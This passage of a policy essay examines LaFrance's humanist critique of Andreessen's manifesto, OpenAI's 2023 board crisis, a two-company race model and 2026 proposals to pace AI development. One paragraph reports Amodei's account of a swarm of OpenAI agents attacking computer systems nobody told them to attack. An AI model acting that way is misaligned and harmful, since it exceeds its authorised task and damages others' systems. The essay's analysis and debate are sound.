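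The other large difference concerns the past, and LaFrance makes Andreessen's complaints sound much more like Marinetti's than they are by quoting only single words. She cites Marinetti's boast in 1929 that Italy's only worthy tradition was "never to have had a tradition", then reports that Andreessen's enemies include "institutions" and "tradition". Andreessen actually opposes "blind deference to tradition", along with institutions that were once "vital and energetic and truth-seeking" but are now "compromised and corroded and collapsing". He is complaining of decline, and he admires the industrialists of earlier generations and thinks people used to give technology the glory it deserved.

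LaFrance's claim about grievance is better supported. Andreessen professes "an absolute rejection of resentment", but he told Pethokoukis that he writes when he reaches "a boiling point" and can't take it any more.

Marinetti did become a fascist. The futurists campaigned for Italy to enter the First World War, and in 1918 he founded a futurist political party. In March 1919 he attended the meeting in Milan at which Mussolini launched the fascist movement, and that year he wrote its manifesto with Alceste De Ambris, a radical trade unionist. LaFrance treats the manifesto as Marinetti's alone and doesn't mention its contents, which included votes for women, an eight-hour working day and a heavy tax on capital. Marinetti broke with the fascists in 1920, when Mussolini was making peace with the monarchy and the Church, and returned once Mussolini was in power. In 1929 he joined the regime's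 new Royal Academy, although he had called for the destruction of academies in 1909.

To support her concession that this "wasn't inevitable", LaFrance points to friends of Ezra Pound who came to fear him or thought he had lost his mind. Pound is an awkward example because he belonged to a rival movement, the Vorticists in London, and took his slogan "Make it new" from an inscription attributed to an ancient Chinese king. The Russian futurists are better evidence. They also loved machines and scorned the past, but their leading poet, Vladimir Mayakovsky, sided with the Bolsheviks. Futurists with similar tastes in art ended up with opposite politics, which suggests that the political struggles around them mattered more than their love of speed.

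The shared passage shows that Andreessen knew Marinetti's manifesto, liked its tone, and either did not mind its author's record or wanted to provoke. It does not establish that he shares Marinetti's politics. Andreessen's patron saints also include Hayek, who wrote against fascism; Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist for much of his life; and John Galt, a character in a novel.

A sympathetic reader, in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, regretted the quotation for a different reason, because Marinetti had boundless confidence in remaking the world, whereas Hayek taught that nobody knows enough to do it. Other writers have been less careful than LaFrance about the link. The blog Third Bit (2026), for example, goes straight from the investor Peter Thiel's contempt for democratic institutions to Marinetti's place on Andreessen's list. Andreessen's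 support for Trump in 2024 does not support that reading, since the reasons he gave concerned government policy toward his industry.

### Klein, Karpf and Buterin

Ezra Klein noticed before LaFrance did that Andreessen's insults fit his own circle, in a *New York Times* column of 26 October 2023 quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023). Klein called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it combines disgust at present-day society with a dazzling vision of the future. The label suits Andreessen's nostalgia better than LaFrance's comparison with the Italian futurists, who rejected the past entirely.

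Klein's main objection is practical. He agrees that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power and that parts of the left undervalue individual achievement. But he notes that Andreessen ignores the rapid progress of solar, wind and battery power, which public policy helped bring about. He also expects Andreessen's contempt for so much of society to turn people against growth. LaFrance cares about who has the right to decide, so her objection would stand even if the manifesto won everybody over.

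Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, is closer to LaFrance. He considers the manifesto a political project to protect investors and founders from "democratic accountability". Karpf was answering the economics blogger Noah Smith, whose Noahpinion post *Thoughts on techno-optimism* had welcomed the manifesto as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. Smith also thinks that good policy has to steer technology, and Karpf replied that this makes Smith a pragmatist at odds with Andreessen.

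His test case was Cruise, a self-driving car company. One of its cars hit a pedestrian and drove on for another 20 feet, and the company then lied to regulators about it, so California ordered it to stop operating there. Andreessen names car crashes among the deaths that AI could prevent, so by his reasoning the regulators might be the ones responsible for deaths. The example shows what is wrong with the manifesto without relying on the comparison with Marinetti. Karpf attributes the manifesto to self-interest rather than to the ideology LaFrance describes, and his explanation is easier to support. But hers can explain why people with nothing to gain from Andreessen's investments might share his views.

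Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Andreessen's belief that technology can make the future far brighter than the present. But in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, he disagrees with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. He argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some can protect people from the dangers that others create. He proposes speeding up protective technologies in particular, an approach he calls "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defence, among other things.

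Buterin's essay supports LaFrance's complaint that Andreessen draws an extreme conclusion from a reasonable premise, because Buterin reaches a different conclusion from the same premise. Andreessen relies on markets to determine which technologies people build, but Buterin thinks people must choose them deliberately, because pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the ones they want.

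## Whether AI must be built, and the humanist response

Buterin assumes that people can choose which technologies to build. LaFrance complains that AI companies behave as if nobody had that choice. She accepts that AI "really could cure numerous diseases", but she thinks OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and their rivals are growing as fast as they can, showing the public little of their work and choosing projects for profit instead of need, as the social media companies did. Her main evidence is the story of OpenAI.

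### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought AGI too powerful and too dangerous to develop for commercial reasons alone. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm to raise capital, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, then many billions more. The nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join him there. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

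LaFrance concludes that scale and profit "won decisively over safety concerns and public accountability". She relied on early reports that the directors thought Altman was putting speed ahead of safety, but later evidence suggests that they mainly distrusted him. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI had hired to investigate, found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

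LaFrance was therefore probably wrong about the main issue in the quarrel. Toner's account still connects it to safety, since directors cannot supervise safety if the chief executive misinforms them. LaFrance's point about accountability is stronger. OpenAI had given its board the power to overrule commercial interests, but an investor and the staff undid the board's decision in less than a week. The public, however, had never had any more say over the directors than over Altman.

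OpenAI has since moved further in the direction LaFrance described. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

### The inevitability claim

LaFrance defines the "philosophy of inevitability" behind the AI race as the idea that "if you can build something new, you must". She had earlier objected to this idea on Technically Optimistic, a podcast hosted by the Emerson Collective's chief technology officer, by asking, "Just because you can build it, should you?"

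Her two quotations do not quite match her definition, which describes a duty to build. Zuckerberg was making a prediction when he said of Facebook, "If we didn't do this someone else would have done it." Altman told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that in a properly functioning world AGI would be "a project of governments", and OpenAI went on building it. He seems to have meant that a company had to build AGI because governments were not doing so. He was not claiming a duty to build whatever is possible.

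OpenAI's leaders explained the reasoning that year in *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to make the world much better. They also thought trying to stop it would be risky and very hard, because the benefits were so large and the number of builders kept growing. They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits on AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this.

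The belief extends beyond technology founders. In The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis* (2019), former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and warned that anyone who tried to halt it would give up the future to others. Not everyone who holds the belief welcomes the prospect. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed employee of a large AI company says that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point" and expects it to leave people permanently without power, which he calls "not my preferred outcome".

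Even if a technology is certain to be built, its builders are still responsible for how and when they build it. Friendster and MySpace came before Facebook, so somebody would very likely have built a huge social network. But another founder might not have run secret experiments on users' moods or kept a majority of the shareholder votes.

### A race between two companies

LaFrance treats the claim that AI is inevitable as an ideology that excuses the people who build it. The claim could also be accurate, if companies are in a race in which one company's restraint changes almost nothing. The two readings call for different remedies.

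Suppose companies A and B are developing the same kind of AI, and each can race or go slowly. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and the risk of disaster.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B goes slowly, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. In this case the inevitability claim is true, because if A alone holds back, A loses and the technology arrives anyway. Persuading A's founder to abandon a philosophy would achieve little, but a law that imposed a penalty of more than 1 on racing would make going slowly the better choice for both companies, whatever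 their founders believed.

Now suppose a company that races against a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4, because customers and good engineers leave. If A expects B to go slowly, A does best by going slowly too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A still races. The companies may therefore race only because each is sure the other will. In that case, believing the race is inevitable makes it happen, and LaFrance would be right to attack that belief. A credible promise, or a way for each company to check what the other is doing, could end the race without a penalty.

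Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI companies do gain from being cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

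### The proposals of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July described a situation closer to the one in the table. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it deliberately. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

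The employees in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, so the headline overstates their request. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements for a slowdown themselves before the government got involved.

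In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but not to slowing down alone, since he thought limits on speed required agreement across the industry and then between countries.

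In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading company. It would also limit how quickly companies could use a much stronger model to build the next one, perhaps by making them wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That leaves the same race as in the table, but between countries, and an American law cannot penalise the other country.

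On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since requiring companies to pass a test before going further is a kind of limit. But the limit means little until somebody other than the company sets the test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue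 building smarter AI".

These proposals count against LaFrance's claim that the technocrats think their power should be unconstrained, since at least two of the most important ones now say the opposite in public. Their conduct is harder to judge. Brockman, who signed the call for limits, had also helped to fund the political committees that fought strict state rules on AI. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and the company decided to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Neither man's company has yet had to obey a law like the one he proposes, so nobody knows how either would behave if complying harmed its interests.

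Critics suspected self-interest. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. Sacks has a reasonable argument about audits and paperwork, for the reason Andreessen and Horowitz gave on their podcast. A speed limit on the most advanced models would mainly restrict the companies that are ahead. But it could also keep them ahead, and Amodei himself wrote in September that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

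Karpf raised a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He insisted that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation changes what is profitable, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. This is LaFrance's point about consent, and it holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because the public has no vote on the rules a company writes for itself, however good they are.

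American competition law gives the companies another reason to seek a slowdown through government. Courts have long let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them, but that protection does not cover private deals. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

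### Could LaFrance's remedies bind an AI developer?

A legislature can forbid a training run or require a licence for one, and a California law of 2025 already makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. LaFrance, who came to support regulation reluctantly, calls for it mainly for the social web and proposes no rule for AI. Legislation may also come too late. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to surpassing human experts in the years Congress may take to pass a law. This argument favours laws that give officials powers to act quickly over laws that fix technical details in advance.

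Antitrust would limit a developer's size and deals, but not what it builds. It might have helped in November 2023, when Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff gave them somewhere to go. In the race shown in the table, though, breaking up A would replace it with two racers. LaFrance's preference for competition fits AI badly because competition is much of what makes restraint so hard, so her remedy for concentrated power could worsen the haste she complains about.

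Rules to protect children can restrict the products children use. California has required special safeguards for minors on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends. Such rules matter to families, but they leave companies free to build AGI for adults.

LaFrance suggests that Harvard, Stanford and MIT form a consortium to put universities back in the lead, since their endowments are worth about $110 billion together. They could spend only a small part of that, because universities usually draw about 5 percent of an endowment each year, or roughly $5.5 billion here, and have already committed most of it to salaries, student aid and purposes that donors chose. Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023.

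The universities' position has also worsened. Burnett (2025), a historian of science at Princeton, describes the Trump administration's deep cuts to their federal grants in *Will the Humanities Survive Artificial Intelligence?*. He also found his colleagues reluctant to face AI. Outside reviewers who urged his department to address it urgently got a "notably cool reception". A consortium could still do useful work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing, but it would have no authority over the companies.

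### Norms and the 2023 essay

LaFrance puts most of her hope in shared norms. She wants people to define ideals for themselves, their friends, their schools and their places of worship, and to question habits such as giving smartphones to teenagers. "Every day we vote with our attention," she writes. Withdrawing attention threatens a social network, which sells that attention to advertisers, more than it threatens an AI company that sells its models to other businesses.

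*In Defense of Humanity* (LaFrance, 2023), published in the July–August 2023 issue of *The Atlantic*, sets out this programme more fully. It begins with the American writer Ralph Waldo Emerson in a Paris natural history museum in 1833, overwhelmed by how closely nature connects everything, including human beings. America was then filling with factories, steamships and railways. Emerson and the other transcendentalists, a circle of writers and radical thinkers, responded with a philosophy in which anyone could find agency and wonder by observing nature. LaFrance wants a comparable movement for the age of AI.

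The online version, *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* (2023), contains her most specific proposals. She argues that people should disclose whenever they use AI to communicate or an AI is present. She thinks this rule could encourage human-only spaces and a less anonymous web. She also wants people to meet face to face more, above all for learning and creative work.

In the same essay, LaFrance writes of machines "that will soon be cognitively superior to us all". She accepts the forecast that the inevitability claim depends on, seven months before she attacks the claim itself. The positions are compatible, because a person can expect something without welcoming it. But most of her 2023 programme is about how to live alongside superior machines and would do little to stop anyone from building them.

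The best reply on her behalf is that ideals come before laws. Legislators rarely forbid what most people consider normal, and a rule that nobody believes in is easy to evade. For example, more than 30 American states had restricted phones in schools by late 2025, after years in which parents and teachers had changed their minds. Disclosure has followed a similar path. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. LaFrance's essay did not prompt this rule, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, but the rule makes a norm almost identical to hers a legal duty for developers.

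LaFrance's ideals may well shape how people use AI over a generation, but the companies are making their decisions about superintelligence much sooner than that. Factory reform was also slow. Massachusetts, Emerson's home state, did not limit women's factory work to ten hours a day until 1874, four decades after his visit to Paris.

### The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI

In the 2024 essay, LaFrance insists that people's intellectual output is not "a mere training manual" for AI that will mimic and plagiarise them. On 29 May 2024, four months after the essay went online, *The Atlantic* announced a licensing deal that let OpenAI train its models on the magazine's articles and use those articles in ChatGPT's answers, with credit and links. Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive, said he expected AI search to become one of the main ways people navigate the web. The magazine wanted its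 articles to appear there and some influence over how AI products present news.

The deal is awkward for LaFrance but does not refute her. A licence brings consent and payment, which is better than having a company take the work for nothing, although the publisher gave the consent, not each writer. Thompson ran the business, not the newsroom. The Atlantic also kept publishing criticism, including *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026), which describes AI as trained on "stolen intellectual property". Thompson reasoned that if readers are going to use AI search anyway, a magazine that refuses to take part loses readers and changes little. This is a form of the inevitability claim, with LaFrance's own employer in the position of company A.

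### Calls for a new humanism

Others took up the call for humanism in 2026. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), argued for "a new humanism" to oppose "AI successionists", people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans died out. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objected that the label is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want machine-enhanced versions of themselves to replace ordinary humans. If Torres is right, a humanism aimed only at successionists would miss much of what it should oppose. The Humanist's *The Case for a Human-Centered, Runaway AI* (2026) blames a more familiar ideology that treats growth, profit and competition as unquestioned goods.

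AI companies have adopted the word "humanist" too. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he said would work in the service of people. Microsoft also publishes a magazine on the theme, which began with The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026). Suleyman may mean it, but the word doesn't commit Microsoft to anything an outsider could check, such as disclosing that a chatbot is a machine.

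The movement LaFrance called for has yet to appear on any scale. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* observed in July 2026 that Americans viewed AI unfavourably but that "no organized movement" had developed against it. This leaves out small campaigns such as PauseAI, which has organised protests since 2023. But the best-known appeal to slow AI that summer came from employees of the companies building it.
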